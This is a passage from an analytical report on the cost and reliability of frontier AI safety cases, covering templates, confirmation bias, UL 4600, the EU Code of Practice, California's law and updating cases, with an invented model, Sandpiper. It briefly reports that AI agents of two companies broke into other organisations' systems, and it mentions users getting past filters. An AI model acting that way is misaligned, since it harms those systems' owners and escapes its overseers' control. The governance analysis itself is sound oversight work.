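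Honest people can have this bias. Suppose Sandpiper produces working attack code in one of 200 attempts. A tester looking for danger would want to know what was different about that attempt, and might point out that a million similar attempts could succeed 5,000 times. Given the same result, someone writing an inability argument might record a failure rate of 99.5%, well within the threshold, and investigate no further.

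Engineers disagree about how serious a problem confirmation bias is in safety cases. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 debate on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor saw no sign of systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. They knew of companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment both to civil aerospace certifiers and in safety-case proceedings. Leveson (2014) objected there that an opponent was using a much narrower definition of confirmation bias than psychologists do.

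The contributor's experience is also mostly about assessors, who check other people's arguments, whereas confirmation bias is likely to be strongest in the people who write them. Habli and colleagues think some of Leveson's objections rest on false premises but find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Their view seems about right, though nobody appears to have measured how often the bias changes a safety case's conclusion.

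Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar worry about frontier AI. He thinks writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" on researchers, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Joshua Clymer, who led one of the 2024 proposals, expects the opposite, and thinks most of the value of safety cases will come from clearer thinking.

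A template probably makes Greenblatt's worry more pressing. The cyber template opens with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which is written before anyone has run a test. A developer that finds a dangerous result has to either reject the whole template or find a way to explain the result within it.

### The critique of frontier AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's objection fairly describes how AI researchers use safety cases, but not safety cases done properly. They warn that AI developers could end up with "paper safety", in which they use the document to rubber-stamp a decision. They recommend doing the risk assessment first, starting during development, and basing the argument on its findings.

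They illustrate this with the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The developer first traces the ability to information in the training data, but can't remove all of it. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also has the model reason about safety rules before answering. Finally, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more safeguards.

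A template that covers only deployment has no place to record decisions about training data, even though removing dangerous material from that data might work better than any later safeguard. Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion by Clymer's group that regulators could turn safety case arguments into hard standards. They think a safety case should stay flexible and specific to its context, so a template should not become a set of rules.

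Their example draws on published research about several models, so it can't show how well their proposed method works for one developer. They acknowledge it is still unclear which hazards a frontier developer should look for. Doing hazard analysis first also doesn't remove confirmation bias, since the Nimrod's contractor had a list of hazards too and left many of them open.

### Cases that nobody understands

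A well-written safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may no longer be true, because companies make decisions under time pressure and AI can produce text that appears coherent without any person having understood it.

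Drafting software can save a company most of the time it takes to write a safety case, but even an accurate draft can leave the company less able to respond when a safeguard fails. Suppose a language model writes a correct 500-box safety case for Sandpiper overnight, and the head of safety approves it after reading a summary. A month later, users discover how to get past one of the filters. The case may well explain which claims depended on that filter, but nobody at the company remembers, and nobody can say whether the service should stay online while staff check the case.

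Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's June guidance, operators should be open about where they used AI in a safety case, including to draft text, and should oversee the results appropriately. Disclosure takes almost no effort and helps reviewers see where to look, but it can't show whether anyone at the company understood the argument.

### What the remedies cost

Most of the remedies require people to do some of the thinking that a template lets them skip. In the earlier invented example, a template saved 36 person-days on each case, not counting the work on the template itself. The table gives estimates of how much of that saving each remedy would use up. All the workloads are invented.

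| Remedy | Extra work | Person-days | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason beside each copied statement | 60 statements, 20 minutes each | 2.5 | 7% |
| A search for hazards outside the template | Five people for two days | 10 | 28% |
| Required defeaters | 24 objections, two hours each | 6 | 17% |
| Independent review | Time for outsiders to learn the system, on top of the usual review | 12 | 33% |
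| Tests of the decision-makers' understanding | Three leaders and one examiner, two days each | 8 | 22% |
| All five | | 38.5 | 107% |

The remedy that takes the least work is to put a blank beside each copied statement, where the writer explains why it is true of this version and names who checked. In the bank example, the writer would have to name someone who could shut down the bank's copy, and would discover that nobody at the company could. The blank is useless if the writer lets a language model invent the reason, so the writer should have to give a name or a record that a reviewer can check.

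The search for hazards follows from Feakins and colleagues' advice to begin with risk assessment. People who run the system should take part, since a Nimrod crew could have quickly corrected the claim about the hot-air pipe. Much of this work is risk management rather than documentation, so a developer that already keeps a good list of hazards would need to do little more than compare it with the template.

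Requiring defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, addresses Leveson's and Greenblatt's objections most directly. The template could require the writer to give these reasons before the supporting evidence, and to list every relevant test, including the one where analysts solved 14 tasks. Barrett and colleagues suggest some useful prompts, such as whether the case leaves out awkward facts or plays down the views of experts who disagree. The writer can still pick objections that are easy to answer, so someone else should write at least a few of them.

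Clymer's group suggested going further and reviewing a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. A separate risk case could also take more time than the template saved. If structuring it took half as long as structuring the safety case, it would take 45 person-days.

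Independent review is the most expensive item in the table, and it can fail. Independent scrutiny of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did not catch its errors. Under the Ministry of Defence manual, reviewers should now be free from undue commercial, peer or rank pressure, but independence isn't enough if they only read the paperwork. At an AI company, reviewers should repeat some of the tests and talk to the people who ran them. According to Kelly's article, the skill of challenging an argument is often missing, so a developer may have trouble finding suitable reviewers even if it can pay for them.

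To address the problem of lost understanding, Barrett and colleagues propose a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which the person making the decision argues that they understand enough to make it. They must show that they can explain the safety argument, follow its reasoning, predict how it would change if some evidence were weaker, challenge it and say how it could be revised. They must show the same abilities for the system, the decision itself and the choice of how to frame it. The tests include defending the case without automated help and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-generated text.

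The decision-maker doesn't have to understand everything. They can rely on an expert if they explain why that expert deserves their trust. They also list what they don't understand and state whether the decision depends on each item. This should save time, because the decision-maker doesn't need to study the details of a test if only its result matters.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The analysis led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which suggests it was more than a formality. However, they have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers, so it is unclear whether passing them shows real understanding. The eight days in the table might also be more expensive than they seem, because six of them are senior leaders'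 time.

Together, the five remedies would take slightly more than the 36 days that the template saves. But a developer should do most of this work for a handwritten case as well. If it already searches for hazards, writes defeaters, uses independent reviewers and tests its leaders, the template adds only 2.5 days for checking copied statements, so it still saves 33.5 days. A developer that does none of this could start with the reasons and the defeaters, which take 8.5 days and reduce the saving to 27.5 days.

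The trial with eight teams could also test whether the remedies work. The researchers would hide a few faults in the evidence file, such as an outdated statement about shutting down the service and a test result that contradicts the main claim. They could then count how many each team reported, with and without the extra blanks.

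## How standards, common forms and guidance change the cost

A template gives a developer a ready-made argument, while a standard sets out what any acceptable argument or record must cover and usually leaves the writing to the developer. A standard can therefore help companies whose systems are too different to share an argument.

### Where the savings and extra costs come from

A developer writing its first safety case often can't tell when the case is complete. If the reviewers expect topics that the case leaves out, they send it back and the writers add them. This happened often with Britain's offshore regulator. An agreed list of topics would probably have prevented some of those exchanges, though not the ones where the company had covered a topic too thinly.

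A standard can also define the terms, so that authors and reviewers share them from the start and can keep them for the next project. The Large Hadron Collider team had to define its own terms partway through.

The saving is largest when several regulators or customers accept the same document. In the invented figures used so far, one case takes 40 person-days of record-keeping and 110 of structuring and review. If three regulators each require a different format, the developer can reuse the records but may have to repeat everything else, for a total of 40 + 3 × 110 = 370 person-days. If all three accept one format, the total is 150. If each also wants an annex that takes ten person-days to write, the total is 180.

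But standards also create work. Staff have to learn each standard and relearn it whenever the publisher revises it, and overlapping standards add more work. Suppose two standards have 200 items each, 150 of them in common, and each item takes an hour to answer. Answering both lists separately takes 400 hours. A developer could instead answer the first list, then spend 15 minutes on each item in the second checking whether an earlier answer will do. That takes 50 hours of checking and 250 of answering, which saves 100 hours. But if the two standards use the same word in slightly different senses, each check could easily take 45 minutes, and then the developer saves no time.

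### UL 4600

Buhl and colleagues cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, as an example of guidance that could make safety cases cheaper to write. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published it in 2020. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard takes a "claim-based approach" and prescribes the topics a safety case must address.

UL 4600, the Underwriters Laboratories safety standard for autonomous vehicles, contains criteria for judging a finished safety case and lets companies design the vehicle however they like. It requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but companies can compile the log by any reasonable method. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*) that nobody could pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to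 it. He valued it because it forces a company to structure its safety argument.

Each clause states a requirement and then lists prompts, which give the writer less to work with than a template does. The cyber template supplies a whole sentence about a model's inability to help an attacker, and the developer fills in the attacker and the target. A hypothetical prompt about heavy rain would only identify heavy rain as something the case has to deal with, and the writer would still have to decide what to claim, how to argue for it and what evidence to collect. Prompts should therefore save less structuring work than a template that fits, but they are also less likely to introduce unsuitable wording.

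The prompts come in four grades, which determine how easily a developer can leave one out:

| Grade | When the developer may leave it out |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Never |
| Required | Only if it is incompatible with the nature of the vehicle, which the safety case must explain |
| Highly recommended | With a recorded reason |
| Recommended | Freely |

A company's reason for leaving out a required prompt is itself a claim, and may need evidence. Suppose a company makes a delivery robot with no seats, and a required prompt concerns passengers who open a door while the vehicle is moving. The company writes that the robot carries only parcels, but an assessor might ask whether a child could climb into the parcel compartment.

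Explaining why items don't apply takes some time, but it needn't take much. If 100 prompts don't apply to the robot and each reason takes 20 minutes to write and check, the work takes about four person-days, far less than writing a full argument for each topic. Learning the 281-page standard and keeping up with its revisions is probably a bigger burden, since UL had reached a third edition by 2023.

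A team can follow every prompt and still write a poor safety case. The scope text published by GlobalSpec describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and the lists of prompts as non-exhaustive. This warning should discourage writers from assuming that the headings cover every hazard, although a tired team can ignore it.

Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that a developer need not disclose any technical information from its safety case to the public or a third party. The assessment report states how far the case conforms to UL 4600 without revealing the case's contents. Customers can read this report instead of reviewing the whole case, so one review can serve many of them, but the report helps very little if they don't trust the assessor.

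An AI company could borrow the grading system, which handles irrelevant items better than a form that requires an answer in every field. Most of the prompts concern vehicles, so the company could not use them.

### The Model Documentation Form

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is the closest thing to a common standard for frontier AI records. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, and it has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they have to comply with the Act either way.

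The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the following:

| Group of fields | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| General information | The company's legal name, the model's name and release dates, proof of authenticity, and any earlier model it is based on |
| Model properties | Architecture, main design choices, types and sizes of input and output, number of parameters |
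| Distribution and licences | How people can get access, on what terms, and what else comes with the model, such as code or data |
| Use | The acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of AI system, and the hardware and software needed |
| Training process | The main stages, and the reasons for key design choices |
| Data | Types, sources and amounts, how the company obtained and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases |
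| Computing resources | Training time and amount of computation |
| Energy | Energy used in training, and the computation needed to run the model |

Fifteen of the fields have a recommended length, from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process, for a total of about 3,000 words. Recommended lengths are a simple way to control cost because writers know when to stop, but they don't limit the research required. If nobody recorded how the company acquired the rights to an old dataset, the 300 words on data sources could take weeks.

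The form is for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and businesses that build the model into their own products. A single form is cheaper than three, but developers must enter some facts twice. For example, they give the AI Office the computation used in training to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but give national authorities only the order of magnitude. Businesses receive their part of the form automatically, while the authorities must request theirs and explain why they need it. Developers must also keep old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market.

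A completed form is not a safety case, because it has no field for a claim that the model is safe. A company could fill in every field truthfully for a model that was too dangerous to release. The form does help to define the scope of a safety case, and some entries could serve as evidence in one.

### The safety and security model report

The third chapter of the code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (European Commission, 2025), comes much closer. It covers only models with "systemic risk", which currently means those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign must write a company-wide framework and a report on each model. The last column of the table shows which parts of the report correspond to parts of a safety case.

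| Part of the model report | Main contents | Role in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Capabilities, versions, expected uses, the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt (standing instructions) | Scope |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margins; when that would stop being true; how the company decided | Argument and decision record |
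| Risk assessment | Risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results, testing methods, and at least five random samples from each evaluation | Evidence |
| Safeguards and security | What the company has put in place, how it meets the requirements, and the limitations of the safeguards | Evidence |
| Plans for six months | Expected development methods, capabilities and new safeguards | Helps predict when the case will need revising |
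| Outside reports | Findings of independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason there were no evaluators | Evidence and review |
| Changes in the risk landscape | New training methods, for example, or reasoning that people find harder to read | None; it informs the regulator |

The framework sets the objective, or what counts as safe enough. CSET explains that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must define it in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release.

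The reasons for proceeding are a safety case in most respects. The main difference is that a company doesn't have to split its justification into smaller claims or state which test result supports which claim. It could write five pages of general reasoning followed by 200 pages of results, and leave the AI Office to connect them. Buhl and colleagues found the same weakness in system cards. A developer that already has a safety case could reuse its argument in the report almost unchanged, but one that starts with the report would still have to do much of the structuring a safety case needs.

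Some of the requirements guard against faults templates can introduce. For example, the code requires every relevant result, so Sandpiper's developer could not have left out the set of tasks that contradicted its case. The random samples also let an outsider see what the model produced, not just the examples the company liked. They should be cheap to provide, since exporting 60 samples from 12 evaluations takes little staff time, although somebody may have to check them for dangerous content.

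Judging by its deadlines, the AI Office seems to care most about a company's argument for proceeding. A company normally has to give the Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days, but the company must still submit an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes in the risk landscape. The extension therefore gives a company more time to write up its records, but not to finish its argument.

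Over time, updates could take more work than the first report. Companies must update a report when they have good reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a change in the model's tools. They must also submit an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when they haven't changed what the model can do. If each update took 30 person-days, two a year would add 60, or 40% of the 150 needed to write the original case. Signatories can save some of this work by referring to information they have already given the AI Office, and smaller companies may provide less detail.

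The share of the report that is new work varies by company. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the third draft of the chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. But CSET thinks the final chapter goes far beyond current practice. Both can be right, because each measure may be followed by five companies without any one company following them all. A company with a relevant passage in a public policy would also still have to write the entry about its particular model, so the overlap probably saves more time on the framework than on the report.

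### What signing the code is worth

CSET expects companies that sign the code to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that demonstrate compliance in other ways. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, likewise think the alternatives may attract greater scrutiny. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The saving therefore depends on how the AI Office acts, and is less certain than it would be if a complete report always sufficed.

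The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) states that the Office would continue to use informal "technical compliance dialogues" first and turn to formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient. The dialogues let a company find out what the Office thinks of its documents before any penalty is at stake.

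The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups. The first concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

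The training summary has an official template separate from the Model Documentation Form. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 public summaries in early August and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. So a common form doesn't ensure that companies fill it in, even when the law requires it.

The Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that officials planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

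These steps don't yet show how detailed a model report has to be. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision that accepts or rejects one, and until it does, cautious companies have a reason to write too much. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. If a person-day costs €1,000, another 100 days of documentation would cost that company €100,000, which would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a fine by about 0.03 percentage points. A few published examples of acceptable reports, with trade secrets removed, might save developers more time than another set of instructions.

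### Common formats for single records

Other projects standardise smaller parts of the paperwork. In its "Zero Drafts" project, NIST, the American standards agency, prepares early text with public comment and then offers it to formal standards bodies. One draft, which NIST outlined in 2025, is about documenting AI models and datasets and would mainly affect record-keeping. If its headings closely matched those of the EU form, a developer could enter most facts once, but if they were slightly different, the developer would have another list to compare.

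STREAM, a 2025 proposal by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting evaluations in model reports. It began with tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and provide a three-page template and examples of good reporting. A developer following STREAM explains what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions.

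A STREAM entry corresponds closely to the evaluation section of an EU model report, where the company must describe how it ran and scored each test, how it brought out the model's full ability, and how the results compare with human scores. A well-written entry could therefore go into the EU report with few changes. It could also serve as evidence in a safety case, but a well-documented evaluation can still test the wrong thing, and the developer would still have to argue that the result makes the overall risk acceptable.

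Guidance can also be sample text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows what a company-wide framework might look like for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU code, and less on California's frontier AI law and METR's own comparison of company policies. An EU-style template from METR offers wording for unacceptable levels of risk, risk scenarios, evaluations and safeguards. A company can safely copy the headings, but it should be more careful about copying the risk levels, because a framework exists to record the company's decisions about those levels.

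### One model under European and Californian law

Comparing California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act with the European rules shows how far one document can serve two jurisdictions. As enacted in 2025, the Act requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, so a model between the two thresholds needs only the European report. The table assumes that the model is above both thresholds and that its developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and so must meet California's fuller requirements.

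| California requires | Already in the European documents? | What the developer still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| A website and a way for people to contact the developer | Partly; the code requires contact details for the AI Office and for businesses using the model | A contact route for the general public |
| Release date, supported languages and types of output | Mostly, in the Model Documentation Form | The list of supported languages |
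| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes, in the form | Almost nothing |
| A summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Yes, in much more detail, in the model report | A public summary that fits California's definition of risk |
| The extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Yes, in the model report | A shorter public version |
| Other steps taken under the company's framework | Mostly, if one framework serves both laws | A check against the commitments made for California |
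| Regular summaries, for a state agency, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Only in part | A separate submission, by default every three months |

A developer can reuse most of the facts from its European report in its Californian one, but less of the text. The AI Office receives the European report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, while anyone can read the Californian one. The European report may describe exactly how to get past a safeguard, so the developer can't simply publish it. California allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but the developer has to describe and justify them. Writing a summary that leaves out the sensitive details will often be quicker than redacting a 200-page report and explaining each redaction.

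The definitions of risk also differ. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In Europe, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a developer's European section on cyber offence covers only how much the model helps a human hacker, the developer would have to add material for California on attacks by the model alone, and might need new tests to support it. It could leave the section on manipulation out of the Californian summary or keep it in, since companies may publish more than the law requires.

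Where the two laws differ only in degree, a developer can follow the stricter one and satisfy both. California requires companies to keep the unredacted version of what they publish for five years, while Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives ten years for European safety records. Keeping everything for ten years adds little cost beyond storage. Incident reports are harder to combine. Under the European code, companies have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, while California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can record the facts in one internal log, but its staff have to apply two definitions of an incident and send reports to two authorities.

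The cheapest approach is probably to write the European report first and plan its summary for publication. California accepts the information as part of a larger document such as a system card, so the summary needn't be a separate report. OpenAI has taken a similar approach at company level, with a governance framework meant to align with both laws. Soder and Prović go further and suggest that governments recognise each other's assessments. That would save the developer a second review as well as a second document, but regulators would first have to agree on which risks the assessment should cover.

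## Reusing a safety case for a new model or a customer's product

Documents that satisfy two regulators at release start to go out of date when the developer changes the model. The developer then has to work out how much of the old safety case still holds. A customer that builds the model into its own product has much the same problem, but with a safety case that another company wrote.

### Why upkeep can cost more than the first case

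In the invented figures used so far, a safety case takes 150 person-days after set-up. A developer that changes its model every quarter and rewrites the whole case each time spends 4 × 150 = 600 person-days a year. If each change affects only a fifth of the case, the four updates take 4 × 30 = 120 person-days.

Even 120 is 80% of the cost of the original case, and the developer pays it every year. The calculation also assumes that somebody already knows which fifth to rewrite. If it takes *T* person-days to find the affected parts, and they make up a share *f* of the case, then

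annual upkeep = U × (T + 150f),

where U is the number of updates in a year. With four updates, *f* at a fifth and *T* at eight person-days, upkeep comes to 152 person-days, slightly more than the first case took. Looking for the affected parts is still much cheaper than rewriting everything. At these values, the search would have to take more than 120 days per update before a full rewrite became the better choice.

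The share *f* depends partly on how the writers built the argument. The cyber argument for Sandpiper, the invented language model, had 12 branches of 15 boxes each. A new threshold for one type of attacker affects one branch, or about 8% of the boxes. But all 12 branches rely on the claim that testers brought out the model's full ability. If someone discovers a much better way of prompting, the company has to rewrite that claim and replace the scores in every branch.

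### An update, step by step

Suppose the company trains Sandpiper further on computer code and lets it use a web browser.

The company first has to notice that something relevant has changed. That is easy here because its own engineers made the change, but a case can also go out of date while the model stays the same, such as when someone publishes a new jailbreak. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to run quick evaluations at set trigger points throughout a model's life. A company can define these trigger points by date, amount of training computation, or changes in who can use the model.

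*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes a system to manage these revisions semi-automatically. According to Lee and colleagues, the system links claims to live measurements called Safety Performance Indicators, and Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a cyber template. For Sandpiper, one indicator might be the number of hacking requests that the filter catches each week. If the number rose suddenly, the company would know which claims to review. A fall is harder to interpret, because it could mean that fewer people are trying or that they have found wording the filter misses.

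The company next has to identify which evidence the change has invalidated. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires an impact analysis when a modification affects earlier work. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) quotes the standard as requiring the team to determine which software modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities it must repeat. In conventional software, a change might affect two modules out of 50. A language model is harder to divide into separate parts, and further training on code could change its answers on any subject. The company should therefore treat every test of the old version's behaviour as out of date. Evidence about people, procedures and the surrounding software may still be valid.

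After that, the company looks for the claims that depend on the invalid evidence. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm, GSN-IA, that does this for conventional systems. Engineers give it a description of the system before and after the change, a list of the differences, the safety case, and a record of which parts of the case concern which parts of the system. It then marks each element of the case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". Applying the same labels to Sandpiper by hand might give this result:

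| Part of the old case | Effect of the update | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentices without the model solve 12 of 40 hacking tasks | None, since the volunteers didn't use Sandpiper | Reuse |
| Data analysts using Sandpiper solve 6 of 40 | The result describes the old version | Revise |
| Sandpiper cannot raise an analyst to an apprentice's level | The claim rests on the old score | Recheck |
| The tasks resemble real attacks | A model with a browser might attack in other ways | Recheck |
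| Staff can shut down the service within an hour | None, if the service and staff are the same | Reuse |

Distinguishing revising from rechecking saves a lot of work. Every item of evidence ultimately supports the top claim, so if the company rewrote everything that a change could affect, it would rewrite most of the case. Many of the higher claims need only a quick check once the new results are available. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes the aim as reusing the original case "as much and as soundly as possible". An AI developer could probably use an algorithm like GSN-IA for its filters, access rules and staff procedures, but it has no comparable description of what goes on inside the model.

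Finally, the company repairs the affected claims or withdraws them. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), a claim can become nonsense after a change, stop reflecting what the operator intends, or conflict with new data. The company can delete a nonsensical claim, such as one about a filter that Sandpiper no longer has. If the company decides to admit the public, a claim that only registered companies use the service no longer reflects its intentions, and the writer has to rework the scope. Conflicts with new data are the most serious problem. If analysts solve 9 tasks with the new version, the company can keep its inability argument, with a smaller margin. If they solve 14, rewording the claim won't help, and the company has to argue from safeguards or hold back the update.

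Rerunning the tests may need the least staff time of these steps, because computers can do much of the work. Most of the 30 person-days would probably go to rechecking and to defending any result that has moved closer to its threshold.

### How engineers trace changes in practice

The best evidence about this work comes from *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 97 practitioners. They came from 16 fields, with aerospace the largest, and had worked in 28 countries. The researchers asked them how they found out what else a change affected. One possible answer, "fully manual", covered methods such as reading documents and asking colleagues.

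| What had changed | Share who traced the effects fully manually |
|---|---|
| Source code | 32% |
| Requirements | 40% |
| Results of safety analyses | 41% |
| Safety cases | 56% |
| Information about reused components | 59% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% |

Software helped least with assumptions, which are easy to forget because they often describe the surroundings rather than the product. De la Vara and colleagues cite the 1996 loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as a result of poor management of this kind of change. The rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which had a different flight path. AI developers can make the same mistake when they move a model from a chat window, where a person reads each answer, into an agent that acts on its own.

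Half of those who answered said that in most or all of their projects they lacked adequate tools, and 47% said that as often they had difficulty estimating the effort a change would take. Experience made little difference to how often people reported such problems. A company may therefore struggle to budget for M, the cost of an update, even after years of practice.

De la Vara and colleagues found it more worrying that about 29% of respondents said changes had affected their safety cases in few projects or none. They suggest three possible reasons: engineers might make most changes before the safety case refers to the parts in question, the changes might not matter to the argument, or companies might be failing to update their cases. The survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but low upkeep costs could mean that a developer is ignoring its safety case after release.

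The survey is ten years old, relied on volunteers, and didn't measure hours. *ACCESS* (2024) also reports that people trace changes mostly by hand, but it takes this from an earlier study. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) mentions newer methods, including some that use machine learning or language processing to find the affected parts of an argument, and another that needs people to weed out false alarms. False alarms are tolerable because they can be checked fairly quickly. If a tool flags 100 parts and a person needs ten minutes to check each, the whole list takes about two working days. Missing an affected part is worse, because a false claim could stay in the case until somebody relies on it.

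### Relying on an earlier model under the EU code

When a company reassesses a model, the EU code (Samwald et al.) lets it keep the parts of that model's previous risk assessments that are "still appropriate". Sandpiper's developer could therefore keep its apprentices' scores, but would have to explain why they still apply.

A separate provision covers a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Normally, a company must have independent evaluators test its model. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the company can avoid this if it shows that the new model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the code. The comparison depends partly on the two models' benchmark results. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company with a qualifying model also need not publish a summary of its model report.

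These exemptions save on outside review and publication, but the company still has to assess the new model's risks before putting it on the market. They therefore reduce V, the cost of review, more than they reduce the work of structuring the argument. If the models are alike, the company can reuse much of the earlier report's reasoning, but it must check that each part applies to the new model.

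It isn't clear how many models will qualify. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Campos calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and presents it as one reason why the code mainly affects the most advanced models. The example framework in METR (2025) includes a heading for similarly safe models under risk assessment. That seems sensible, because a company that sets its test for similarity in advance can't adjust it to suit a model it is eager to release.

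Relying on an old safety case fails most clearly when new training adds a dangerous capability. If the new Sandpiper helps analysts solve 14 hacking tasks instead of 6, the old report's main argument is false for the new model, even if the two are otherwise similar. A company might miss this if it compared only general benchmarks. A model can refuse harmful requests as reliably as its predecessor and still be far more useful to an attacker who gets past the refusals.

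Equal scores can mislead too. Lee and colleagues give the example of a developer who infers that a diagnostic tool is safe because it has the same architecture and safety features as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface is new. But if the new interface shows doctors the AI's diagnosis before they examine the patient, they may check it less carefully. Lee and colleagues warn that such analogies weaken as systems diverge in design or context.

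Small changes can also add up. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for frequently updated systems. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update, and one of its arguments is that the new version is not significantly worse than the previous one. Suppose Sandpiper's developer accepts any increase of up to two tasks. Scores of 6, 8, 10 and 12 would all pass, yet after three updates the analysts would perform as well as apprentices, which the original case ruled out. The pattern also calls for fixed limits on the live indicators, which would help if the hacking score were one of them. The developer could also compare every version with the first one it assessed.

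A later discovery about the old model can also undermine the new model's safety case. Under the code, companies must reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if safeguards become less effective, capabilities change materially, or a serious incident involving one of their models or a similar model suggests that the risks are unacceptable. If a company has based its safety cases for four models on one earlier assessment and that assessment turns out to be flawed, the company has to repair all four, so it should keep a list of which cases depend on which.

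### Component safety cases in vehicles and railways

Companies in established industries can reuse each other's safety arguments. The maker of a part writes a component safety case, which states what the part does safely and under what conditions. The maker of the finished product can then build on it without repeating the supplier's work.

A supplier of brake sensors, for example, may not know which cars will contain them. It could claim that a sensor almost never gives a wrong reading if the sensor stays below 85°C and the car checks the signal every ten milliseconds. The carmaker cites this claim in its own safety case and shows that its car meets both conditions. If the engine would heat the sensor beyond the limit, the carmaker has to move the sensor, shield it or find new evidence. Dividing the argument in a similar way might have helped the oil-drilling company that objected to writing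 a separate case for each of its identical rigs.

The standards have different names for these conditions. Barrett and colleagues cite the "assumptions of use" in ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, and the "safety application conditions" in EN 50129, a railway standard. Under IEC 61508, the supplier provides a safety manual.

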